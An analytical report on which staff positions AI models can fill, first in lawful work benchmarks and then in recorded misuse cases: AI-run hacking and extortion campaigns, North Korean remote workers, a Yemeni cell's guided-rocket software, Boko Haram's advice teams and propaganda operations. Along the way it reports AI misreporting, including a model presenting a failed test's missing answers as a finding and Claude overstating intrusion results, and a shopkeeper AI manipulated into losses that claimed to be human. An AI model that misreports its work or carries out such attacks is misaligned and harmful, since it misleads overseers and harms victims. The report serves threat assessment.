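| Stepnogorsk's staff couldn't work from the documents | Technicians who had done the work before | Only the part that words or video can convey |
| Soviet facilities didn't share what they learned | A coordinator with access to every site | Plausibly, if the leaders let it see everyone's work |
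| The American programme lacked steady support | Somebody like Groves | It could draft the briefings but not win the allies |
| South Africa's director diverted resources | An independent auditor | It could spot irregularities in honest records |

The adviser's position is the easiest of these for AI to fill. Recent models outscore human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, although it consists of written questions. An AI adviser might help secret programmes most, because they have had to choose between loyal people and competent ones. The South African dentist could have kept his post and asked an AI system about the biology, but he might not have known what to ask or when to doubt the answer. Somebody like Aum's chief biologist, who had training in a neighbouring field, would probably have benefited more.

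The technician's position would be much harder for AI to fill. At Stepnogorsk, the staff failed for two years on their own, then needed three more years to succeed with the designers working beside them. An AI system that explained the process as well as the designers did might have saved the first two years, but to save more, it would have had to reduce the number of experiments needed to adapt the process to the site. Olvera reports that AI can already comment on laboratory work through live video. Even the most sceptical experts she interviewed expect general-purpose laboratory robots to take over more of the technician's skilled work eventually, but today's automated laboratories need experts to set them up for each new kind of task.

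A coordinator mostly reads, compares and passes on information, which is desk work that suits AI. One system could process every site's reports and identify where one team had solved another's problem. But the Soviet leaders kept those teams apart on purpose to protect secrecy. A system holding all the reports would undo that, because anyone who got into it could learn about the whole programme. Its output would also depend on the data staff entered, and people who falsify results because they fear their superiors would probably enter false results too.

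The manager's position depends on authority. Aum could tell without better analysis that its product had failed, since the mice were unharmed. It needed somebody whom Asahara would obey, or at least listen to, but he had surrounded himself with followers. An AI system, which he couldn't punish, could have given him an honest opinion, but he could still have rejected it.

A good adviser might even have talked Asahara out of biological weapons. After his programme failed, he came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Olvera's practitioners think that for almost any goal, an attacker could do better with a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. If AI had filled the adviser's position at Aum, the sect might have given up on biology sooner and put more of its money and its dozen trusted people into sarin.

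## Can AI do a whole job, or only parts of one?

Nobody has put AI into the positions that held back Aum Shinrikyo or the Soviet programme, but researchers have tested it on a good deal of lawful work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) reported in November that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Graders marked each model's work by hand against that standard, giving Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models met the lower standard expected of a contractor on one task, which was analysing a data centre.

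In an earlier round, in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

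Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. If the two rounds' scores are comparable, Fable also gained 17 points in about a month.

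Some of the failures were specific to one task. When Epoch asked for a graphic in its house style, Fable 5.1 included too much information for the chart to be easily read, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Other failures would do harm in almost any position. In November's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key finding and preferred their own output to better work by people. Anyone who holds a position has to decide whether a piece of work is good enough, whether to start again and what the boss needs to hear about it, though job descriptions rarely list these decisions as tasks.

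In its October pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on answer length that was too low for the systems it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those systems. A group that relied on an AI researcher like this one might believe a test that had failed, whereas Aum Shinrikyo made the opposite mistake and ignored a test that had worked.

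### Whole projects and simulated workplaces

Epoch's tasks come from one unusual employer. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work, with 240 complete projects from freelance platforms in fields such as architecture, game development, data analysis and video production. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of human work, worth over $140,000, according to Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs*. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six, to a professional standard. The best score was still below 5% in mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out later and may well do better.

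At these success rates, handing over a whole project hardly saves any time. The projects average about 25 hours of human work. If checking the AI's attempt takes an hour and a person has to start from scratch whenever it fails, a 2.5% success rate raises the expected time to 25.4 hours. A 5% rate would save 15 minutes, and a 50% rate would save 11.5 hours. Failed attempts often contain something usable, so the real saving would be larger, but somebody would have to find the usable part.

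In the same month that the index appeared, researchers at OpenAI published a much more favourable result. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. The tasks were based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and experts compared each AI product with a human one. The best models' work was approaching the professionals' in quality, and scores had been rising roughly linearly.

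The type of work explains some of the gap between these two results. Bing Liu, research director at Scale AI, which helped create the Remote Labor Index, told Tech Brew (2025) that agents are good at writing reports, solving software problems and combining data. They have more trouble with complicated tools, ambiguous briefs and long projects. Some of the agents' submissions were corrupt or empty files. A criminal gang needs letters, spreadsheets and translations far more often than it needs an architectural model, so the index probably understates how much of the gang's desk work AI could do. GDPval probably overstates that amount because its tasks are clearly specified.

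*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests more of what a position involves. It simulates a small software company and gives AI agents everyday work there. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a later benchmark based on the same company, an agent has to use the company's chat, file-sharing, code and project-management services, and get information from colleagues played by other language models. The best agent on *TheAgentCompany* completed 30% of the tasks by itself, mostly the simpler ones.

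That result is now old, and low scores on newer tests don't necessarily mean that agents have stopped improving. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed about a quarter of the tasks in a July benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, but those tasks differed from the ones in the earlier test. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) deliberately used demanding expert work in fields including biology, finance and cybersecurity, and the best model scored 12% at the start of November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by the end of the month, though it did badly at software engineering. A model that scores 12% on the hardest parts of an expert's job might still be able to do most of an ordinary clerk's job.

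AI can also finish some very long projects. In MirrorCode, another of Epoch's tests, a model has to recreate a whole program without seeing its source code. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 56%. Epoch estimates that the hardest programs would take a human engineer weeks or months. One run on a large task lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. The original program provides a precise target, which few office projects have. Length therefore seems to be less of an obstacle than working out what the finished product should be.

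### Why scores on separate tasks run ahead

An AI can meet most of a project's requirements on average and still rarely complete the project, because the chances of meeting each requirement multiply, as in Kremer's model. If it meets each of ten requirements 82% of the time, and the failures are independent, it will meet all ten in only 14% of attempts. If it always misses the same two and meets the other eight, it will average 80% and never complete the project. *TheAgentCompany* also gives agents partial credit for reaching checkpoints, so an agent's score can exceed the share of tasks it completes.

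Whoever writes a test has already done part of the job by deciding that the work needs doing, gathering the files and describing the result. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when they had more context. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, at roughly 40 minutes per task. An administrator does many tasks like these each week, but someone first has to notice that they need doing, for example that a customer's record is out of date.

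Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes an example from tax work. A homeowner moved out of a flat in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An agent correctly answered that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that the owner would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale were delayed. On a test limited to the two dates, the answer would have been marked correct. Surge sells training data to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but an accountant who failed to mention the deadline would have served the client badly.

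Hong, Burnham and Bye add two reasons for distrusting benchmarks in general. Test designers prefer work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for a particular test. Such training needn't involve cheating, but it can make a model much better at well-specified coding problems without making it much better at deciding which problem to solve.

Whether AI can fill a position also depends on how good the work has to be. In an MIT study that Fortune (2026) describes, graders scored AI's work from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning just good enough to use without edits. In late 2025, models reached 7 on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of reaching 9 never exceeded 50% at any task length. A hostile group can set its own standard. An extortion letter only has to be clear to the victim, so AI might fill the gang's letter-writing position long before its work could meet Epoch's standard.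 A group buying specialised equipment has less freedom, since a small mistake in an order could make the delivery useless or attract attention.

These tests can understate AI's usefulness too. Epoch allowed one attempt and no help, but a new employee asks questions and learns from a manager's corrections. The grading scale for staff positions measures whether AI fills the position, so a model that fails could still do most of the work under supervision. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) found some evidence of this in a survey of 1,106 employed adults. A fifth said AI now handles at least one task they used to give to a colleague or contractor. People don't always describe their work accurately, and a colleague who loses one task usually keeps their job.

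A group that wants to keep its prompts away from an AI company would have to fill roles with weaker models. Open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own machines, struggled even with the well-defined tasks in Epoch's October round.

### An AI shopkeeper

The best-known attempt to give AI an ongoing job is Anthropic's *Project Vend*. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with help from the AI safety company Andon Labs. The model lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

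Selling a cube and politely answering a customer are easy tasks. The AI shopkeeper failed to protect the business from its customers over many conversations, a part of the job that tests seldom cover. An AI negotiator in an extortion gang would face people with much stronger reasons to manipulate it than Anthropic's staff had.

The second phase, covered in Anthropic's December report on *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models. The Decoder, a technology news site, adds that the project also gained better tools and expanded to New York and London. The business became profitable, but the AI still made legal errors and people could still manipulate it. The Decoder attributes this partly to the AI being too friendly, though developers usually want an assistant to be friendly. A shop can survive a few bad bargains, so its profitability doesn't show that the AI could work unsupervised in a position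 where one mistake would expose everybody.

### AI in place of a colleague

The closest controlled test of AI as a substitute for a colleague took place at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, randomly assigned professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants developed proposals in a one-day online workshop for real problems in their own business units, such as new products or packaging. Expert evaluators scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which had involved AI.

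The published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* covers 791 people and 550 proposals. The table gives the average gain in quality, in standard deviations, over a person working alone without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. A colleague added 0.24 to the work of a person without AI, but only 0.02 to that of a person with it. These estimates are imprecise, and the difference between pairs with AI and pairs without it was not statistically significant, so a second person might add more than the table shows.

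AI also made up for some of the absent colleague's expertise. Research staff working without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups wrote more balanced proposals when they used it. This could matter a great deal to a small group that has to choose its members for loyalty and so has gaps in its expertise.

But everyone in the experiment knew the business well. Those who worked alone had been with the company for about 12 years on average. The experiment tested whether AI could replace the second member of a pair when the first was experienced, and offers little evidence about what a novice could do with AI. The researchers also formed the pairs at random for a single day. A team that had worked together for years would have had the shared knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers so important in weapons programmes, and might have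 been harder for one person with AI to match.

No one had to carry out a proposal, either. AI improved people's ideas but helped them much less in choosing among them, where human judgement remained valuable. Two years later, Epoch's researchers found a similar weakness in much stronger models, which preferred their own work to better work by people. A four-person group using AI might therefore have many good plans and still pick a bad one.

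*The Cybernetic Teammate* cites a laboratory study in which teams with an AI member did worse overall, even though the AI was better than people at the task. The human members trusted one another less and coordinated badly. An analyst who adds an AI system's output to that of the existing staff could therefore overestimate their combined output.

### Teams of agents and AI managers

Companies have also begun to use AI agents in large teams. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. In early October, the system's function was still unknown. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, which is as many hours as ten full-time employees work in a year, although agents and people don't get the same amount done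 in an hour.

Whether the agents made the discovery by themselves is in dispute. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as the Copenhagen team's unpublished work, which the team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them.

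Which positions the agents filled depends on who chose where to look and which results to follow up. If people made those choices, the agents did the work of a large junior staff under a human head of research, but if the agents made them, they filled the head's position as well. Even in the first case, this is role addition, since hardly any laboratory could hire 950 people for a day. But searching a database is unusually easy to divide, because each agent can take a different part and one agent's mistake needn't spoil the others' work. Adding agents would help much less with a project in which every step depends on the one before.

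There is less evidence about AI managers. In the second phase of the shop trial, Anthropic put an AI "chief executive" above the AI shopkeeper. The shop became profitable, but it also had better models and tools by then, so the manager may not have caused the improvement. A manager built on the same model as the shopkeeper might also have the same tendency to please customers, and so approve discounts it was supposed to stop.

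### Which positions AI can nearly fill

The table applies this evidence to the kinds of positions a hostile organisation might have. Its judgements are inferences from lawful work.

| How close AI is | Positions | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly fills them | Translator, writer of routine letters, maker of simple charts, programmer working to an exact specification | Somebody can say precisely what is needed and quickly see whether it is right |
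| Needs close supervision | Bookkeeper, researcher, negotiator, buyer, coordinator | The work includes noticing problems, resisting manipulation or deciding what matters |
| Can't fill them because of physical presence | Courier, laboratory technician, person who receives deliveries | Somebody has to be there |
| Can't fill them because of trust or legal identity | Account holder, recruiter, leader | Other people have to accept an individual's word or signature |

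The boundary between the first two rows is moving quickly. Epoch's basic chart task crossed it in 2026, and other well-defined work is likely to follow. Positions in the second row may take longer, because an agent that gets better at each task won't necessarily notice a question nobody has asked. AI could still save a group much of the labour in these positions. A bookkeeper who spends an hour a day checking AI's entries might do the work of several bookkeepers, if the errors are visible in the entries. A missed deadline leaves no entry to check, so the supervisor has to know the job well enough to notice the omission.

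That requirement affects which people a group needs. The calculation for the invented purchasing office treated the hours of the three desk workers who remained after AI took over most of the paperwork as interchangeable. But supervising an AI bookkeeper takes someone who understands accounts, and supervising an AI researcher takes someone who can recognise a faulty experiment. A group with one good generalist could probably manage several AI clerks, but a group with no scientist would struggle to supervise even one AI scientist.

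Whether AI can fill the positions in the last two rows depends much less on the quality of the model. The need for trust is a less absolute barrier than the need for physical presence, because a supplier who deals with a buyer only by email may not know or care that an AI system writes the messages. But the supplier might insist on a meeting before a large or suspicious order, and the group would then need a person who knew enough about the purchase to answer questions.

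## Which positions has AI filled in recorded cases of misuse?

In recorded cases of misuse, AI has worked as a hacker, a programmer, a purchasing clerk, an editor and a military adviser. These records supplement tests on lawful work as a guide to what AI could do for a hostile organisation. Most come from AI companies, which ban the accounts they catch and publish some of what they find. The largest recent collection, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes surveillance and biology cases, but its cases on hacking, conventional weapons, procurement and propaganda contain the most information about staffing.

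Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical misuse. Minor attempts that failed would probably not appear. Each company also sees mainly what people do with its own models, so it often can't tell how many people an operation has, what other tools they use or what happened afterwards. Nobody has run the same operations without AI, so Anthropic's claim that an operation would once have needed a team of skilled people rests on its investigators' judgement.

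### Hackers and the people who direct them

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, in an extortion campaign that may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude looked for vulnerable networks, helped to break into them and sorted the stolen files. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, then wrote the demands, which ran from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The criminal supplied standing instructions, including how to rank targets. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

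This case resembles the invented extortion gang with only its leader left, except that AI helped with the break-ins as well as the supporting work. It is therefore evidence that one person with AI can do a small gang's work, but we can't tell from it which part of AI's help mattered most.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a larger operation by what the company believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators chose the targets, then software they had built around Claude divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to copies of the model. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People approved the important steps, such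 as moving from scouting to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding what to take.

Anthropic gives timings for two parts of this campaign. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. Even if the longest reviews went with the shortest runs, people spent only ten minutes per hour of AI work, the rate assumed for the invented purchasing office. Claude probably does more in an hour than a clerk would, so the real saving in staff time may be larger.

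But the timings may not include all the checking. Claude often overstated what it had found, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to verify its results. Anthropic could confirm only a handful of successful break-ins. Hackers can at least catch a bad password by trying it, but the homeowner whose AI tax adviser left out a deadline had no similar way to catch the error.

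By 2026, many more groups were working this way. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the group publicly known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents monitored the group's malware and repaired it when security products began to detect it. People still chose every target, but otherwise stepped in mainly to revise the agents' instructions. This is stronger evidence that AI can fill a position than a high score on a set of tasks, because the agents identified what needed doing without anyone asking.

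AI also did some of a coordinator's work for a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who targeted about 50 organisations. A lead agent divided the work among other agents, and shared records let each session continue from the last. Thirteen more agents collected public military and policy documents on a schedule, including when the operators were away. The group took students' data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. The operators built the systems, read the results and carried out many of the intrusions themselves with AI's help.

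The criminal cases involved fewer people or looser groups. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. The operators often didn't understand the systems they were attacking and left the details to the AI. In another case, a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, broke into at least 14 of them, and built a search engine for people connected with a political movement.

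In most of these cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. The extortionist of August 2025 is a partial exception, since Claude helped set the prices. Anthropic adds that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. AI's share of the work is therefore a poor measure of the damage an operation causes.

Anthropic attributes the change to labour. It argues that the attacks were of familiar kinds and that AI now does the scouting, tool-building and data processing that once required large teams. This supports a role-based view, but the group with the two undergraduates complicates it. One of that group's AI workflows found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month, and finding such flaws is the sort of hard step that a task-based assessment would test.

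### Programmers for people who can't program

North Korea places workers in remote technology jobs abroad under false identities and takes their pay. These workers used to need years of training at the country's best universities, so its training capacity limited how many it could send. Anthropic found operators who seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude but were keeping engineering jobs, some reportedly at Fortune 500 companies. About 80% of their Claude use was consistent with already having a job, and 10% was interview preparation.

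In effect, the person supplied the name and the presence, and AI did much of the work. The operators apparently couldn't tell whether the AI's code was right, but they didn't need to, because their employers reviewed it and sent it back with comments. A secret group that uses AI internally would need its own reviewer.

Anthropic concludes that AI has removed the training bottleneck for North Korean operators, and suggests that each one can now probably hold several jobs at once. The evidence for this is indirect. People ask AI about things they don't know, so a competent programmer's questions might make them look less able than they are. Anthropic also couldn't observe how many operators North Korea would have placed without AI.

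A UK-based seller of ransomware (software that locks victims' files until they pay) is a clearer example of role addition. The seller marketed packages on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller couldn't have built the encryption or fixed faults without Claude. If so, Claude filled the developer's position in a business that otherwise had only a salesperson.

### Engineers and reviewers for weapons

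Anthropic describes six weapons-related cases from 2026: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni case most closely resembles a written staffing plan. A cell in the north of the country was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes, and used Claude "in place of human software engineers" to write guidance software. The cell assigned coding to one copy of Claude, research to another and review of the first copy's code to a third, while its members acted as the lead engineer.

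The cell test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. The cause isn't public. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many of their requests, and the company has no evidence that the cell put a working weapon into service. This staffing plan may have been weak because the reviewer was a copy of the programmer, so the two might have missed the same mistakes.

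The cell had already built simulation software that works without Claude, so when Anthropic banned its accounts, it lost the AI engineers but kept some of their work.

Two of the Chinese cases involved paperwork and software for military development. One person, apparently working with a defence manufacturer, used Claude to write a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to stop torpedoes. After each draft, Claude also criticised the proposal in the role of a hostile expert. Another person, whom Anthropic linked to military research institutions, used Claude to build about 16 modules of software for planning electronic warfare and attacks on air defences, and went through 12 versions. In Russia, what seems to have been a small freelance team used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones and tested parts of it on real hardware. The team used eight of its nine accounts only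 for ordinary freelance work.

The people developing weapons software in these cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, and AI took over some of the programming, writing and reviewing. The cases are therefore good evidence that AI can do the work of additional staff on an existing weapons project. They provide very little evidence about whether a group without an engineer or a workshop could start one.

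### Clerks, editors and a personnel manager

In a real case much like the invented purchasing office, a self-described procurement manager at a design bureau in Moscow used Claude to help buy goods with both civilian and military uses. Claude searched for suppliers, drafted enquiries in three languages, wrote tender documents and prepared briefings for the manager's director. Together with software that operates a web browser, it collected prices for about 40 items per tender, merged spreadsheets and kept the records up to date. According to Anthropic, Claude and the browser software fully automated work that would otherwise have taken a procurement clerk a lot of time.

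The manager still directed the work and answered to the director, and other people had to supply and deliver the goods. One message concerned an order that had supposedly been shipped, but Anthropic couldn't confirm who all the final customers were. Anthropic also doesn't say how many clerks the manager had before, so the change in headcount can't be calculated. The case supports the assumption that AI can do most of a purchasing office's paperwork. It provides less evidence about the assumption on checking, because nobody recorded how long the manager spent checking.

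A Chinese user described leading a three-person team that wrote and edited intelligence reports. Over dozens of sessions, Claude collected public information about foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers, edited the team's work and drafted briefings for senior officials. One product was a 23-page report, and others had appendices of about 45 pages. The three people may have been doing the work of a much larger office, but a team of three could also have written long reports before it had AI, only more slowly or less often.

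The propaganda cases are better evidence of what happens when AI fills a position that wasn't the bottleneck. A French advertising agency, which lacked readers rather than writers, used Claude to write and rewrite stories for about 70 invented news sites. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, far more than a small newsroom could, but most of those that Anthropic identified attracted hardly any readers.

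A Russian operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to turn its talking points into scripts and posts, which its radio station broadcast every day and local news outlets picked up. Anthropic rated how far each campaign spread on a six-category scale, putting this operation in category four and the French one in category two. AI did similar writing in both, so the difference in reach is probably due much more to the station, which already had listeners, than to the AI.

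The same operation also used Claude to help manage its human staff. Claude wrote job descriptions, employment contracts and a disciplinary procedure, scored employees' articles, and recommended whom to keep and whom to dismiss. The criteria included political loyalty. Claude did part of a manager's job but didn't replace the manager. The person running the operation set the criteria and could ignore the recommendations, and employees presumably took the contracts seriously because a person with authority backed them.

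### Advisers to Boko Haram

Company records rarely reveal how a whole organisation uses AI. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge studied this by interviewing former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the study, published in July 2026, draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members. They included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024, according to ADF Magazine. The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, according to Juelich's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says that gaining people's trust took a long time and that the access came from almost a decade of work on the group.

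The former members said they had used AI to solve problems with weapons, explosives, tactics, security and logistics. For example, commanders asked it how to get past the trenches around fortified bases. According to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, factions set up dedicated teams of five to 20 people to question AI models and pass on the answers for daily operations. Islamic State, to which one of the two factions belongs, had provided training since about 2023, along with paid subscriptions.

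These teams are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI reduces headcount. Boko Haram gained an adviser on many subjects, but it assigned as many as 20 people to consult it. This may be a good use of staff for a large insurgency, particularly if one team can serve many commanders. A cell of four couldn't staff such a team, although its members could ask the questions themselves. Former Boko Haram members also said that AI helped them coordinate attacks with smaller units, which would reduce the number of fighters needed for each attack.

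Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) summarises Juelich as arguing that AI is becoming an "organizational capability". That is close to a role-based conclusion, and the dedicated teams and training are good evidence for it. AI's effect on the group's attacks is much less certain. The study relies on what former members remember and choose to tell, and they may not know whether an attack succeeded because of AI. The group also had other help, and eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* mentions the internet and expertise from foreign and local fighters.

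HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* notes that the group's use of AI was still conventional, although some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the US think tank CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Juelich's findings are compatible with this, since better vehicle repairs, planning and weapons maintenance could together make the group more dangerous without any one of them being a breakthrough. But most of the reported use dates from 2024, so the study can't show what the group could do with the models of late 2026.

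### What Google's investigators found

The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of other companies' AI as well as Google's own model, Gemini. Google's Mandiant investigators also examine break-ins from the victims' side, so Google has a somewhat wider view than a company that studies only its own accounts. In one case, attackers used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the system dealt with technical problems without an operator.

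State-backed hackers used AI for more ordinary work. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* reports that an Iranian group used it to find email addresses, research people and translate, and that a Chinese group used it to profile targets, write messages and fix bugs in its software. These are the jobs of a researcher, a translator and a technical assistant. Google's investigators agree with Anthropic's that AI lets attackers work at a scale associated with larger and richer groups.

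In September, Google said it hadn't seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, and that one Chinese-linked group had got no further than trying to build one. Anthropic's report from the same month describes operations that ran for hours or days with minimal human input. Both findings can be true, because people still chose the targets in Anthropic's cases. Google's finding may also have quickly become outdated. In late October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warned of intrusions at machine speed by attackers using agent-based tools, and the November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

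Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attack tool that exploited a previously unknown software flaw. It was the first such tool Google had seen that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker had planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first. A list of staff positions would include someone who develops such tools, but the danger here came from the quality of the work on a single hard task, which a task-based test would measure better.

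### How much of each position did AI fill?

The table applies the grading scale for staff positions to the clearest cases. The grades are judgements based on the published accounts, and an investigator with the full records might change some of them.

| Position | Who used AI | Grade | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector of public documents | Chinese-speaking hacking group | Fills it | Built the system and read the results |
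| Maintainer of malicious software | Russian espionage group | Fills it, or nearly | Revised the instructions |
| Hacker | Chinese espionage group, 2025 | Does most under supervision | Chose targets, approved key steps and checked results |
| Purchasing clerk | Moscow procurement manager | Does most under supervision | Directed the work and dealt with the director |
| Weapons software engineer | Yemeni cell | Does most under supervision | Divided up the work and test-fired the rocket |
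| Ransomware developer | UK-based seller | Adds it for the first time | Marketed and sold the product |
| Military adviser | Boko Haram | Helps | Asked the questions and acted on the answers |
| Personnel manager | Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Helps | Set the criteria and made the decisions |

AI got furthest in work where a machine could test the result, for example by checking whether a security product still detected a program, and least far in work that required somebody to exercise authority or risk their life. This broadly fits the evidence from lawful work, except that hackers have given AI more independence than a careful employer probably would. They can often take that risk, because a failed attempt on one company matters little if they have dozens of others to try.

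None of these cases includes evidence that AI displaced an existing member. The groups seem to have used it to do more, or to do things they couldn't do before. This is only weak evidence for the earlier argument that role addition matters most for groups that struggle to recruit, because a company that sees only an account's activity would rarely learn that somebody had left.

### The 832 banned accounts

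Individual cases can't show how common this misuse is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture of hacking, based on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample is still selective.

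Most of these users had AI do a programmer's job. About 69% used it to develop tools, mainly malicious software, but only 6.5% used it for lateral movement (getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network). The multi-agent operations in Anthropic's case studies are therefore unusual, at least for the period up to March 2026.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat posed by the user, how much the AI model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Kremer's model instead multiplies the chances of success at each step. Under multiplication, a user who had built working malicious software but had no known victim would score zero. Adding avoids this, but an operation with no chance of succeeding can still get a high score. Guru and colleagues say the score measures how concerning a case is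 and doesn't predict whether an attack will work.

The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation in scores. Technical skill was also weakly correlated with the score (0.28) after the researchers removed skill from the score itself. The Chinese group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the highest score, 100. It had used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. According to the researchers, the group stood out for its orchestration, meaning that its system linked the stages of an attack and let AI decide what to do next.

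This result seems to favour a role-based assessment. Orchestration resembles a coordinator's work, and the catalogue of techniques has no entry for it. An analyst who counted the listed techniques that AI could help with would have ranked the most dangerous group alongside many ordinary ones.

A good task-based assessment looks for the bottleneck instead of counting techniques, and the data give that approach some support. The strongest marker of a high-risk account was using AI for lateral movement. The 54 accounts that did so had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. However, Anthropic designed the score to include the model's contribution, so a group that hands more of an attack to AI will tend to score higher whether or not it does more damage. The case for orchestration also rests mainly on one group.

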